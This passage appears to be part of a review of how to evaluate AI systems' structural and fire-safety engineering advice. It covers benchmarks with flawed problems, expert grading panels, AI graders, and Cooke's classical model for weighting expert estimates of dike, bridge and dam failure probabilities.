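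The wording of the form made a large difference. In a second round, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. With the new form, Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 with the old form in the same round, and Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. But Opus 4.8 also solved 19 valid problems instead of 24 and wrongly rejected two. Sonnet 5.5 rejected three more impossible problems and solved four fewer valid ones. An owner who changes the form to catch more flaws should therefore retest the system on valid problems.

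The second round also showed how unstable such scores can be. With the original form, Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs. A day or two later, with the same prompts and model name, it rejected only 12. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its replies vary more than three runs had shown. Solving scores can vary too. GPT-6-Sol solved 23 of the 25 ordinary problems in its first run, but over three runs it solved only 16 of them all three times.

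Yang and Wang chose the problem types partly because Sonnet 5 had done poorly on them, so its low scores aren't typical of its performance in mechanics generally. The models also had only text and no tools, while many engineering agents can call a solver.

### Fire engineering questions

Tests of fire engineering advice began more informally. In *Large Language Models in Fire Engineering*, Hostetter, Naser and colleagues (2023) asked early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard 27 questions on subjects such as evacuation, sprinklers and the fire resistance of structures. Some resembled questions in the American licensing exam for fire protection engineers, and others were questions a student might ask, such as "What is fire engineering?". The researchers compared the replies with published literature and their own knowledge, and judged ChatGPT somewhat better. They gave no numerical scores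 against which to measure later progress, and both chatbots are long out of date.

Naser later led a much larger test, the *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026). It has 57,750 questions across nine fields of engineering. About 6,300 of them concern fire, including structural fire engineering, evacuation and computer modelling of fires. Each field has seven kinds of task, such as calculation, design and troubleshooting, at three levels of difficulty.

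Seven models answered about a tenth of the questions, and three AI models marked each reply from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. GPT-5 averaged 4.48, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 4.30, while the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 2.96. Fire science was among the hardest fields for most models, and design questions were the hardest kind of task for all of them. But these marks measure how well a reply matches a reference answer written by another AI model, GPT-5 Mini.

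### When models agree

Checking more than 50,000 reference answers by hand would be very expensive, so Naser and colleagues estimated the error rate from agreement between models. They argue that if a reference answer is wrong, the strongest models will give the right answer and score badly for contradicting the reference. The strongest models scored 3.0 or below on only 1.7% of questions, and Naser and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the share of wrong references.

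The argument fails wherever the strong models make the same mistake as the reference, because they then score well. It also fails if the markers are too lenient to mark a correct reply down to 3.0 when the reference is wrong. If a share e of the references is wrong, and a share s of those escapes detection for either reason, the check catches e × (1 − s). It flagged 1.7% of questions, so e can be as high as 1.7% / (1 − s). This is 1.7% if no errors escape, 3.4% if half do, and 17% if nine in ten do. The share s can't be estimated from the scores, because a shared mistake scores as well as a correct answer.

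There are reasons to think that s isn't close to zero. OpenAI made the top-scoring model, one of the three markers and the model that wrote the references. It also made GPT-5.1, which Naser and colleagues used to check the quality of a sample. They say that the models that wrote, answered and marked the questions share no training pipeline, but models from one company probably share much of their training data. Models from different companies also learn from many of the same textbooks. If a design code has changed since those textbooks came out, the models may all give the old rule. Naser and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may refer to superseded standards.

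They also argue that wrong references affect all models equally and so don't distort the ranking. This doesn't hold for shared mistakes either. If GPT-5 repeats an error by GPT-5 Mini but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, GPT-5 gets a higher mark even though its answer is worse.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they use different methods and are unlikely to make the same mistake. Yang and Wang's two solvers meet this condition for the arithmetic. For the two-span beam, one method works from forces and the other from stiffnesses, so mistakes in both are very unlikely to produce wrong answers that match to one part in a million. However, both solvers start from the same description of the beam, so their agreement can't show that the description fits a real beam.

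Language models are more likely to make the same mistake when a problem has a tempting shortcut. Yang and Wang found that the wrong answers of the middling models mostly matched known textbook shortcuts. Two models that take the same shortcut will agree with each other, and may also agree with the correct method on one of the results. In the curved strip example, a common simplification gave the snapping force to within 0.3% but got the bending moment at the clamps wrong by 68%, so someone who compared only the forces would have missed the error.

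A modest amount of checking by engineers would settle much of the doubt about ERI. By the rule of three, if they checked 300 randomly chosen reference answers and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all reference answers were wrong. This bound assumes that the engineers would recognise a wrong answer, but it holds whether or not AI models share mistakes. Naser and colleagues plan to add a smaller set of questions with expert-verified answers.

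### Hazards outside the question

Even with a perfect answer key, a benchmark tests only the problems that someone thought to pose. Suppose an engineer asks whether two exits are enough for the 200 people on one floor of a building, and the system correctly answers that the code requires two. The attached plan shows that both exits lead to the same staircase, so one fire could block both. A marker who compares the reply with the key will give it full marks whether or not it mentions the staircase.

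The impossible problems come closer to testing this kind of attention, since nobody told the models to look for a flaw. But each flaw concerned the quantity the model had to work with, and the problem contained everything needed to find it. In practice, the danger may be in a part of the structure that isn't mentioned in the question, or in something nobody recorded. ERI's questions are also tidier than real work, and Naser and colleagues warn that such clean problem statements omit many of the constraints engineers face.

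Evaluators could hide a hazard in a realistic project file, ask a routine question about something else and record whether the system mentions the hazard. This would test safety advice better than another thousand calculation questions, though it could still cover only hazards the evaluators had thought of.

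## Expert panels that grade AI advice

Most safety advice cannot be checked against an answer key. Two competent engineers can read the same file on a corroded beam and disagree about whether the beam can stay in service. An evaluator can still ask a panel of engineers to grade the advice, much as senior staff at a firm check the work of juniors. The reliability of the grades depends on how the panel works and how many errors its members miss.

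### Setting up a panel

The evaluator should choose the cases before seeing any of the AI system's answers. A random sample of inspection files would contain mostly sound structures, on which almost any adviser does well, so the evaluator needs to add files on dangerous structures and files too incomplete to support an answer. The files should stay as untidy as they were in practice. In *GDPval*, a study for OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. GPT-5 did worse when given shorter instructions without hints such as where to find the data.

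Panel members shouldn't know whether a human or an AI wrote the advice, because knowing can raise or lower their marks. In a chemistry study, *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM* (2025), a model seemed slightly better than human experts at creativity and reasoning when the raters knew who had written what. In a separate blind comparison, the two were statistically indistinguishable. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, noticed the opposite bias in Hong Kong, where some raters gave lower scores once they knew an AI had written the text.

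Removing names may not hide from the panel who wrote each piece of advice. Patwardhan and colleagues removed them, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. An editor can put all the advice into one template, and the evaluator can ask the panel afterwards to guess who wrote each piece. If the guesses are much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

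Each member then marks the advice alone, before any discussion, so that the first opinion doesn't influence the others. It also helps if members work out their own answer first. In *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed templates that a program uses to generate engineering problems with worked solutions. They solved one problem from each template by hand before seeing its solution. Later discussion can clear up misreadings, but the evaluator should keep the original marks because they show how far the members disagreed.

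The rubric should weight errors by the harm they could cause. Suppose an assessment of a bridge gets 19 of 20 points right but is wrong about a tie plate that has almost rusted through. It would score 95% on a simple average but fail under a rubric weighted by severity. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of AI agents on natural hazards, also warns that one missing source or calculation can change the estimated severity of a disaster even when average accuracy is high.

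Qiu and colleagues used a rubric with fixed scores, such as 90% for a minor inaccuracy, 60% for leaving out critical information, 30% for fabricated content and 0% for a fundamental misunderstanding. These scores depend mainly on the kind of error, so an answer that fails to mention a locked exit would get 60%, even though the omission could kill people.

An evaluator can measure how often a panel misses errors by planting some in the advice. Gull and colleagues had three experts in each of five branches of engineering review 30 templates, mixed with four that contained deliberate defects. All 15 experts rejected all four, for 60 rejections out of 60. By the rule of three, their miss rate would be below about 5% if the 60 judgments were independent. But those judgments covered only 20 different defects, and the result is weak evidence of how well the experts catch errors that are harder to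 spot.

Evaluators learn more by planting errors of graded difficulty. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Steel Bridge Members*, a Purdue University dissertation, used 30 hands-on inspections of full-size bridge specimens with known fatigue cracks to estimate the crack lengths that inspectors find 50% and 90% of the time. An evaluator could similarly plot a panel's detection rate against error size by planting load errors of 5%, 20% and 50%. The panel should also grade some advice without errors, to show how often it raises false alarms.

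### Panels that have graded AI advice

An early panel had few of these safeguards. *The risks of using ChatGPT to obtain common safety-related information and advice* (Oviedo-Trespalacios, Peden and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers on nine safety topics, including child drowning, falls among older people and crowds at street concerts. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was based on GPT-3.5, specialists on each topic asked it whether an activity was safe and how to make it safer, then judged the replies against research and official guidance.

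The expert reviewers found ChatGPT's safety advice broadly consistent with the evidence, but usually oversimplified and sometimes dangerous. For example, it recommended that people caught in a crowd crush "keep moving forward", which the reviewer considered unsafe. The advice also changed with the wording of the question. ChatGPT urged a machine operator who felt "sleepy" to stop work until fully alert, but gave only suggestions to one who felt "fatigued" or "tired". A panel should therefore see answers to several wordings of the same question.

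The study gave no scores, and the specialists knew they were judging ChatGPT. Each topic had its own reviewers, so it is unclear whether other specialists would have agreed with them. The review of crowd safety criticised ChatGPT for recommending evacuation in stages, and cited research by Milad Haghani, one of the study's authors, that favours evacuating everyone at once. A fire engineer used to evacuating tall buildings in stages might have accepted the advice.

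In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues used a much stricter design. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work. For 220 of these tasks, others in the same occupation compared unlabelled results from models and professionals. Each model produced three results per task, and three people graded each result. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, when graders judged 47.6% of its results to be as good as the professional's or better. A later poster on *GDPval* gives a figure of about 74% for the best model. The occupations include mechanical and industrial engineers, but no structural, civil or fire engineers.

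Matching a professional isn't enough for safety advice, because the professional may be wrong. An AI system that repeated the 2014 load rating of the Fern Hollow Bridge would have scored as well as the engineers who produced it, and the bridge would have stayed open.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were in the comparisons it lost. About 29% of the ratings were "unfit for use" or worse, including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The experts did not rate the winning work this way, so a dangerous error in a well-presented winner could have gone unnoticed.

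Panels are also too slow to show that dangerous advice is rare. Graders in this study took an average of 109 minutes to assess each result. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 pieces of advice are dangerous requires grading 3,000 pieces and finding no dangerous errors. At that pace, one grader would need about 5,450 hours, or three years of full-time work.

Very few panels have graded AI advice on structures, fire or natural hazards. The closest example is a panel run by Qiu and colleagues, who also note that systematic tests on fire safety are scarce. Architects and fire engineers registered in Hong Kong graded five AI systems' answers to open questions about the local fire code. One question was whether a restaurant for about 80 people may have a main exit door that swings inward. The correct answer is no, because doors that serve more than 30 people must open in the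 direction of escape.

At least two raters marked each open-ended answer without knowing which model had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average accuracy score, 66%. GPT-4.1 scored 58%, hardly more than the 57% of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On multiple-choice questions about the same code, the three models scored 86%, 81% and 76%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the raters found major issues in most of the open-ended answers, which a reader would not have expected from the multiple-choice scores. The panel did not mark any answers by human engineers, so there is no way to tell from its marks whether a practising engineer would have done better.

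### How far engineers disagree

Qiu and colleagues left 32 of their 100 open questions out of the results because the raters disagreed too much about the answers. Even so, agreement was only moderate, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.54, so roughly half of the variation in scores came from real differences between answers and the rest from differences between raters and chance. The excluded questions may be the ones on which engineers most need advice. Some have no settled answer, since even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision differently.

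Engineers disagree about real structures as well. For its study *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) had 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies examine the same seven bridges. In routine inspections, they rated the deck, the superstructure and the substructure from 0 to 9. Each part received between four and five different ratings on average. FHWA estimated that 95% of ratings fall within two points of the average, a band that covers half the scale.

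Averaging reduces this kind of scatter. About 68% of ratings were within one point of the average, so the standard deviation was about one point. The average of nine independent inspectors would have a standard deviation of about a third of a point. But the inspectors also avoided both ends of the scale, and they tended to rate parts in poor condition higher than the reference rating. This bias makes weak bridges look safer than they are, and adding more inspectors can't correct it.

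Close-up inspections often missed defects. Inspectors checked steel details with signs of small weld cracks more than 300 times and identified the signs correctly only 12 times. Of the 44 inspectors who did this task, 37 found none. On another bridge, only 3 of 42 inspectors noticed a crack that the researchers had planted. Inspectors who found small defects on one bridge were more likely to find them on another, which is a reason to weight experts by their measured accuracy.

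FHWA also asked 22 teams to map where the concrete of a bridge deck had split into layers. About 19% of the deck had split, and only five teams came within five percentage points of that figure. The areas marked by at least one team covered 69% of the deck, while those marked by at least five teams covered 21% and were in roughly the right places. A panel that counts every member's complaint as an error can therefore end up with mostly false alarms. The researchers could tell that a threshold of five teams worked well because they knew the true extent of the damage, but a panel grading advice usually doesn't have a known answer to check against.

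Engineers' calculations vary too. In *Uncertainty caused variability in preliminary structural design of buildings*, Fröderberg and Thelandersson (2015) asked 16 Swedish engineers to check the structure of the same five-storey concrete building, work out how its loads reach the ground and calculate its stability. Although the task was fairly well defined, the highest calculated load on one column was three times the lowest. An earlier paper, *Structural variability due to the design process*, estimated that the design process as a whole gives strength a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.15 to 0.50. This variation includes the effects of inaccurate theories and the limited range of available sizes, as well as the designer's influence.

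If an AI system had calculated the load on that column, any answer between the two extremes would have been close to some engineer's. A panel can confirm that advice falls within the range of professional opinion, but falling within a range this wide is weak evidence that the advice is right.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

When reviewers work independently, the overlap between their findings also gives a rough estimate of how many errors they all missed. Suppose two engineers review an AI-written assessment of a bridge. The first finds 12 errors and the second finds 10, with 8 in common, so together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14. The second engineer found 8 of the first engineer's 12, which suggests that she finds about two-thirds of all errors. If her 10 are two-thirds of the total, there are 15 errors, and one is still unfound. In general, the estimated total is the product of the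 two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

The estimate is sensitive to the number of errors that both engineers found. If they had only 6 in common, the estimated total would be 20, with 4 still unfound.

The formula also assumes that an error the first engineer finds is no easier for the second to find than any other error. But some errors are obvious and others are hard for everyone to find. Suppose an assessment has 40 errors, and each engineer finds 90% of the 20 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones. On average, each engineer finds 20 errors, and both find about 16 of the same ones. The formula then gives a total of about 24 errors, which is close to the number the two engineers have found between them. In fact, about 16 errors remain, nearly all of them hard.

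Errors that neither engineer could find don't affect the calculation. If both learned from the same textbook to ignore a certain load, the formula gives the same answer whether the assessment contains one such error or ten. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum, provided the errors the engineers report are real. False alarms increase the estimate, because two engineers seldom report the same one.

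Choosing reviewers with different training and methods reduces shared blind spots. One might recalculate the strength of the bridge while the other compares the assessment with site photographs. Planting errors in the assessment gives a second estimate of how many genuine errors it contains. If the two engineers together find 6 of 10 planted errors, their 14 genuine finds suggest a total of about 23, compared with 15 from the first estimate. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the genuine ones, which they may not be if the people who plant them share the reviewers' blind spots.

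### Fluent and conventional advice

One objection to panels is that they reward advice that reads well and follows custom. Some evidence supports the first half of this objection. In the 2025 comparison by Patwardhan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and excelled at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when they gave it extra instructions, mostly about formatting. But raters can partly separate style from substance. Qiu and colleagues asked raters to mark clarity and accuracy separately, and every model averaged higher on clarity.

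A bias towards common practice is harder to detect, because panel members may share it. If most engineers make the same simplification, a panel may pass advice that wrongly relies on it and mark down advice that avoids it. Planted errors can test for this if they look like normal practice. The evaluator could give the panel a load rating with a misapplied buckling factor, like the one for the Fern Hollow Bridge. The evaluator should also include some correct but unusual advice to see whether the panel rejects it.

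Checking advice by calculation is another safeguard, since good prose can't change the result. Gull and colleagues used a program to recalculate the arithmetic shown in AI models' solutions. In up to 23% of a model's correct answers, the program flagged a step that didn't follow from the model's own numbers. Experts reviewed 189 of these flags and confirmed 171. However, when the researchers planted 60 wrongly stated rules in solutions with correct final answers, their automatic checks caught none. Evaluators still need people who know the rules to find this kind of error.

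### AI models as graders

Because panels are slow and expensive, many evaluators use AI models as graders. They usually test these graders by comparing a sample of their marks with human marks. Agreement tends to be high when the AI grader has a reference answer. In *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test of how well AI models read engineering drawings, three AI models vote on whether each answer matches the reference. Human reviewers who marked 90 of the answers blind agreed with the majority vote 95.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.90.

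Graders, even human ones, agree less often when they have no reference answer. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, human experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons, and an AI grader agreed with them on 66%. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reused their tasks with AI graders instead of experts, found that three AI models agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time. As in the ERI benchmark, this agreement doesn't show that the models were right.

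An AI grader may also be good at ranking systems but unreliable on single pieces of advice. In *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* (2026), materials scientists marked 3,200 answers from four AI systems without seeing the automated scores. The human and automated scores consistently put the same system first. But across 16 averages, one for each system on each type of task, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.71. Averaging hides much of the disagreement over individual answers, and an engineer deciding about one beam depends on a single answer.

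The human marks used to test an AI grader must be independent of it. In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), nine engineering students assessed an AI grader's scores for worked solutions, and the scores had a correlation of 0.975 with human judgment. But the students could see the AI's scores while they judged, which may have moved their own marks closer to the AI's. The human reviewers who checked the AI marks in the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues may have been open to the same influence.

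When dangerous advice is rare, even a grader that approves everything will match the experts' verdicts almost all the time. An evaluator should therefore test the AI grader on a sample with many dangerous errors and report what share of them it passes. Gull and colleagues gave four AI graders the 60 solutions with wrongly stated rules, and each detected at most about a third of the errors. Separately, they had three AI models screen 150 templates. The models passed 147, but a majority of the expert reviewers rejected 15 of those in the first round of human review. The researchers used the problems the AI models flagged to improve the templates, and accepted a template only after all three of its human reviewers approved it.

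## Weighting expert estimates of failure probability

Some safety questions require a number that nobody can look up, such as the chance that a dike will fail this year. Engineers can estimate it, but they often disagree widely, as inspectors do when they rate the same bridge. A simple average gives a careless estimator as much influence as a careful one. Structured expert judgement is a formal procedure for obtaining, scoring and combining experts' numerical estimates. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a well-known version, the classical model, in 1991. It tests the experts on questions with known answers, then gives the better estimators more weight.

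### How the classical model works

The analyst asks the experts two sets of questions. Calibration questions have answers that the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. Target questions are the ones nobody can answer. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in those ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

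Suppose there are N calibration questions. Let sₖ be the share of true answers that fell in range k, and pₖ the expected share. The mismatch between the two is

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ),

where an empty range adds nothing. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard tool for comparing observed and expected counts.

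Suppose two engineers, Anna and Ben, each answer ten calibration questions. Anna's four ranges contain 2, 3, 3 and 2 of the true answers, which gives a T of 6.2 and a score of about 0.10. Ben's contain 0, 5, 5 and 0, which gives a T of 2.1 and a score of about 0.55. About one of the ten true answers should have fallen outside Anna's outer values, but four did. If six had fallen outside, three on each side, her score would have been about 0.002.

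Ben may have done well only because his ranges were very wide, so the model also scores informativeness. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretches it if necessary to include the true answer, and adds 10% at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of this span that an expert's range k takes up, the informativeness score is

I = the average over all questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ).

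Say the span is 0 to 100 on every question. If Anna always answers 35, 50 and 65, her informativeness is 0.79. If Ben always answers 20, 50 and 80, his is 0.23. Each expert's weight is proportional to C × I, which is about 0.08 for Anna and 0.12 for Ben, so Ben gets about 61% of the weight. The analyst mixes their probability distributions for the target questions in these proportions. The analyst can also drop experts whose calibration scores are below a cut-off, usually chosen so that the pooled estimate scores best on the calibration questions.

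The chi-squared calculation assumes that the calibration questions are independent. If several of them concern river levels in the same wet winter, one surprise can make an expert miss on all of them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found in simulations that such dependence can make the usual test reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. For three social science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

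This can change which expert gets the most weight. If Anna and Ben's ten questions gave only as much information as five independent ones, T would halve, Anna's calibration score would rise to about 0.37 and Ben's to about 0.79. Anna would then get about 63% of the weight because her ranges are narrower.

### The Dutch flood defence study

Dutch law sets a maximum yearly failure probability for each dike, ranging from 1/100 to 1/30,000. The official models give believable results for short stretches, but together they imply a breach somewhere in the country every few years, which doesn't happen. If the models are too pessimistic, the country will pay for reinforcement it doesn't need. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2022), in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, therefore asked experts about the dikes along the Dutch Rhine, upstream of where tides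 and lakes affect the river.

Thirteen experts took part, most of them flood risk advisers from water authorities, research institutes, universities and consultancies. One withdrew before the target questions. The experts answered 22 questions individually in the first of two half-day video sessions. In the second, they discussed the results and could correct answers to questions they had misunderstood.

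Ten of the questions were for calibration. One asked experts to predict the highest flow in December 2020 at Lobith, where the Rhine enters the Netherlands. It turned out to be 2,794 cubic metres per second. Another asked how many of 29 dikes that overflowed after Typhoon Hagibis had failed, and the answer was ten. One expert changed two answers after seeing the true values. The researchers cancelled both answers, and the method then scored everyone as if there had been only eight questions.

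Calibration scores ranged from about one in a million to 0.66, and only six of the twelve experts scored above 0.05. Informativeness varied much less, from 0.56 to 2.03 on the calibration questions, so calibration largely determined the weights. The two best-calibrated experts, D and E, received about 58% of the total weight. The cut-off that gave the pool its best score would have left only expert D, so the researchers kept all twelve. The weighted pool had a calibration score of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for an equally weighted pool, which is a small difference for so few questions.

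The researchers then estimated the chance of a dike failure in two ways. In the direct approach, they asked each expert for the peak flows at which the chance of at least one dike failing in the river system would be 1%, 5%, 25%, 50% and 95%. They multiplied the chance of failure at each flow by the yearly probability of that flow, and added up the results. For example, if a flood has a yearly chance of 1 in 500 and an expert puts the chance of a dike failure during it at 50%, that flood adds 1 in 1,000 to the yearly failure probability.

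For the dikes as they stood, this gave yearly failure probabilities from 1/30 to 1/17,000, depending on the expert, with most below 1/100. The model results implied 1/15 to 1/100. Most experts therefore thought the dikes safer than the models suggested.

The detailed approach started from existing model results for 525 dike sections. For each way a dike can fail, such as piping, in which water seeps under the dike and carries sand away, the experts estimated how far off the models were. They also estimated how uncertain they were about the water level at which the failure happens. When the researchers used these estimates to adjust the model results, the failure rate ranged from 1/7,500 per year to more than one failure a year. For some experts, the two approaches gave results that differed by a factor of up to 100.

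The high figures came from wide uncertainty ranges. An expert who is very unsure what water level starts piping may give it a 1% chance at a level that occurs every second year. For a single dike, that adds 1 in 200 to the yearly failure probability, five times as much as the great flood in the earlier example. If each of 525 sections independently has a 1% chance of failing at that level, the chance of at least one failure is more than 99%.

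Experts D and E, who received the most weight, gave wide ranges, and their answers implied a piping risk 10 to 100 times higher than the model's estimate. Cooke's method tends to favour experts who give wide ranges, and here those ranges made the failure probability implausibly high. Rongen and colleagues also found no clear relation between an expert's calibration score and how well the expert's two estimates agreed.

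The experts were asked for 5%, 50% and 95% values on both the calibration and the failure questions, but for 1% values only on the failure questions. The yearly failure probability depended heavily on these low values, and nobody had tested whether true answers fell below the experts' 1% values about 1% of the time. Ten calibration questions would have shown little about this even if they had included 1% values, because only one true answer in a hundred should fall below such a value.

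Rongen and colleagues considered the direct estimates plausible because the experts could relate them to known events. The experts discussed the 1995 flood, which peaked at about 12,000 cubic metres per second, and the flow of 16,000 for which the government had designed its river works. Most then expected the first failure somewhere between those two flows. These reference points may have helped the experts reason or simply drawn their answers together. The record of past floods can't show whether the estimates are right, because by the rule of three it would take about 51,000 years without a breach to confirm a yearly probability below 1/17,000.

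### Bridge scour and British dams

Weighting can also change practical advice. For *Vulnerability of bridges to scour* (2017), Lamb, Aspinall and colleagues brought 19 experts from Britain, North America and New Zealand to London to estimate how often floods damage bridges by washing away the riverbed around their foundations. Failure included damage that threatened safety and needed repair, even if the bridge didn't collapse.

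The experts also judged how large a flood should trigger a new inspection. With equal weights, the pooled median was a flood that occurs once in 26 years on average, and the upper value was one in 318 years. With performance weights, these fell to 5.6 and 48 years. An owner who followed the performance-weighted advice would inspect bridges far more often, but the workshop had no inspection results to test which advice was better.

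Weighting considerably lowered the upper estimates of failure probability for a flood expected once in 100 years, but made little difference for one expected once in 500 years. Giving more weight to the better estimators can't supply knowledge that none of them has. The experts thought a well-maintained bridge with deep foundations had less than a 20% chance of failing in the 500-year flood, and a poorly maintained bridge or one with weak foundations nearly 50%, but they also thought the true figure could be below 1% or close to 95%.

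In an earlier British study, *Use of expert opinion elicitation to quantify the internal erosion process*, Brown and Aspinall (2004) asked dam specialists how quickly water can carry soil out of the inside of an earth dam and destroy it. In the first of two workshops, the specialists also rated one another. Some well-regarded experts scored worse on the calibration questions than their colleagues expected, while some who seemed hesitant were better at judging their own uncertainty. A panel that gives the most weight to its most senior or confident members may therefore favour people who are worse at judging their own uncertainty.

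Eleven experts took part in the second workshop, and the analysts gave no weight to the five with the lowest scores. The pooled best estimate was that, once someone had noticed serious erosion, the fastest 2% of dams with a clay core would fail within a day and the slowest 2% would take about four months. In a separate industry questionnaire, however, respondents said that about 75% of the dams in actual incidents would have taken longer than four months to fail.

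The questionnaire doesn't prove the panel wrong. Its respondents estimated what would have happened if nobody had intervened, so their answers are also expert judgements. People may also have had more chance to notice and report slow erosion than fast erosion. The difference matters to an owner because monthly inspections could catch erosion that takes a year but miss erosion that takes a day.

### Whether anyone is an expert on rare failures

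People learn to estimate well when they find out how their earlier estimates turned out. Rae and Alexander (2017) argue in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that experts on major accidents seldom get this feedback. An engineer who puts a structure's yearly chance of collapse at 1 in 10,000 will probably retire without learning whether the figure was right. Rae and Alexander also cite a test in which insurance underwriters judged death rates only slightly better than lay people, although they worked with such figures.

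They do accept that expert judgement may deserve special standing where the causes are local and well understood, and they list the behaviour of loaded structures and the spread of fire among what engineers can analyse accurately. By this standard, an engineer's estimate of the load that would break a corroded beam deserves more trust than an estimate of the beam's chance of failing within five years, because that chance also depends on traffic, upkeep and unnoticed mistakes.

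The classical model requires skill on the calibration questions to carry over to the target questions, but it doesn't require experts to have estimated rare failures successfully before. Researchers have argued for decades about whether the skill carries over. As Rae and Alexander describe the dispute, Bolger and Rowe hold that calibration questions mostly measure skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about dikes but gives sensible ranges could outrank an overconfident dike specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think experts lose it on the target questions.

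The choice of calibration questions affects how convincing this reply is. Mares-Nasarre, Lanzafame and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting the influence of molehills on the stability of river dikes*, asked calibration questions about soil properties and about mole activity in the mating season. An expert could answer either kind of question well and still be poor at estimating how much molehills weaken a dike, which was the aim of the study.

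The true answers to target questions are seldom known in time, so researchers use cross-validation to test whether experts' performance on some questions carries over to others. They set the weights with some of the calibration questions and check the pooled estimate on the rest. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, doubted that performance weights beat equal weights in such tests. He also questioned whether the scoring encourages experts to report their honest beliefs, as a proper scoring rule would.

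Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 33 later studies. Performance weighting scored better in 32 of them, but this comparison favors it because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. When Colson and Cooke held back a fifth of the questions for testing, performance weighting still scored better in 26 studies on the product of calibration and informativeness. Its calibration alone was worse than that of equal weighting, but its much narrower ranges gave it the higher combined score.

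That trade-off may suit someone estimating an ordinary quantity, but it is less attractive for safety, because a range that is too narrow can exclude the dangerous values. An evaluator should therefore report the equal-weight result alongside the weighted one. Equal weighting also has a weakness, because many panel members are poor estimators. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke reported that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

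Cross-validation still compares one answerable question with another. *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments* (Brito and Dawson, 2020) reports a rarer kind of check, which compared experts' estimates with what later happened to a robot submarine. Before missions under Arctic ice, the experts had agreed on the probability that each repair would cure a known fault. On later missions, these probabilities alone did not reliably predict whether a fault would come back, and predictions also had to account for how many months of work the repair required. The experts had not been scored by Cooke's method, so the result doesn't test his weights, but it shows that engineers can misjudge whether their own repairs will work.

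### An AI system on the panel

An AI system could take the same test as the human experts. The analyst would give it the same briefing, ask for 5%, 50% and 95% values, and calculate its calibration and informativeness with the same formulas. The system would then receive a weight and answer the target questions like any other panel member. The analyst could also calculate the pooled estimate with and without the system to see how much its answers change the result.

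The main danger is leakage, in which the answers reach the system under test. Brown and Aspinall made their experts answer every question during the workshop so that nobody could look anything up. Turning off an AI system's search tools is not enough, because it may have learned the answers in training. Rongen and colleagues published their ten questions together with the answers, so an AI system could now score well on them from memory. A question about next month's highest river flow avoids this problem, as the December 2020 question did for the human experts.

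The analyst also has to ask everyone the same number of questions. Anna's pattern of answers scores 0.10 on ten questions but only about 0.006 on twenty, because the same fault is harder to explain as bad luck over more questions. An AI system that answered 300 questions could get a far lower score than an equally well-calibrated engineer who answered ten. If the panel included several AI models, each would get its own weight, so a mistake they shared would count several times.

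The closest published test of this idea used only AI models and was not about engineering. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions from two general knowledge and reasoning tests and asked them to give each option a probability. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights and the rest to test the pooled answers.

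They weighted each model in proportion to the geometric mean of the probabilities it had given to the correct answers, rather than using Cooke's percentiles or his calibration score. A model that was confident and wrong lost weight quickly. If one model typically gave the correct answer a probability of 90% and another 45%, the first would get twice the weight.

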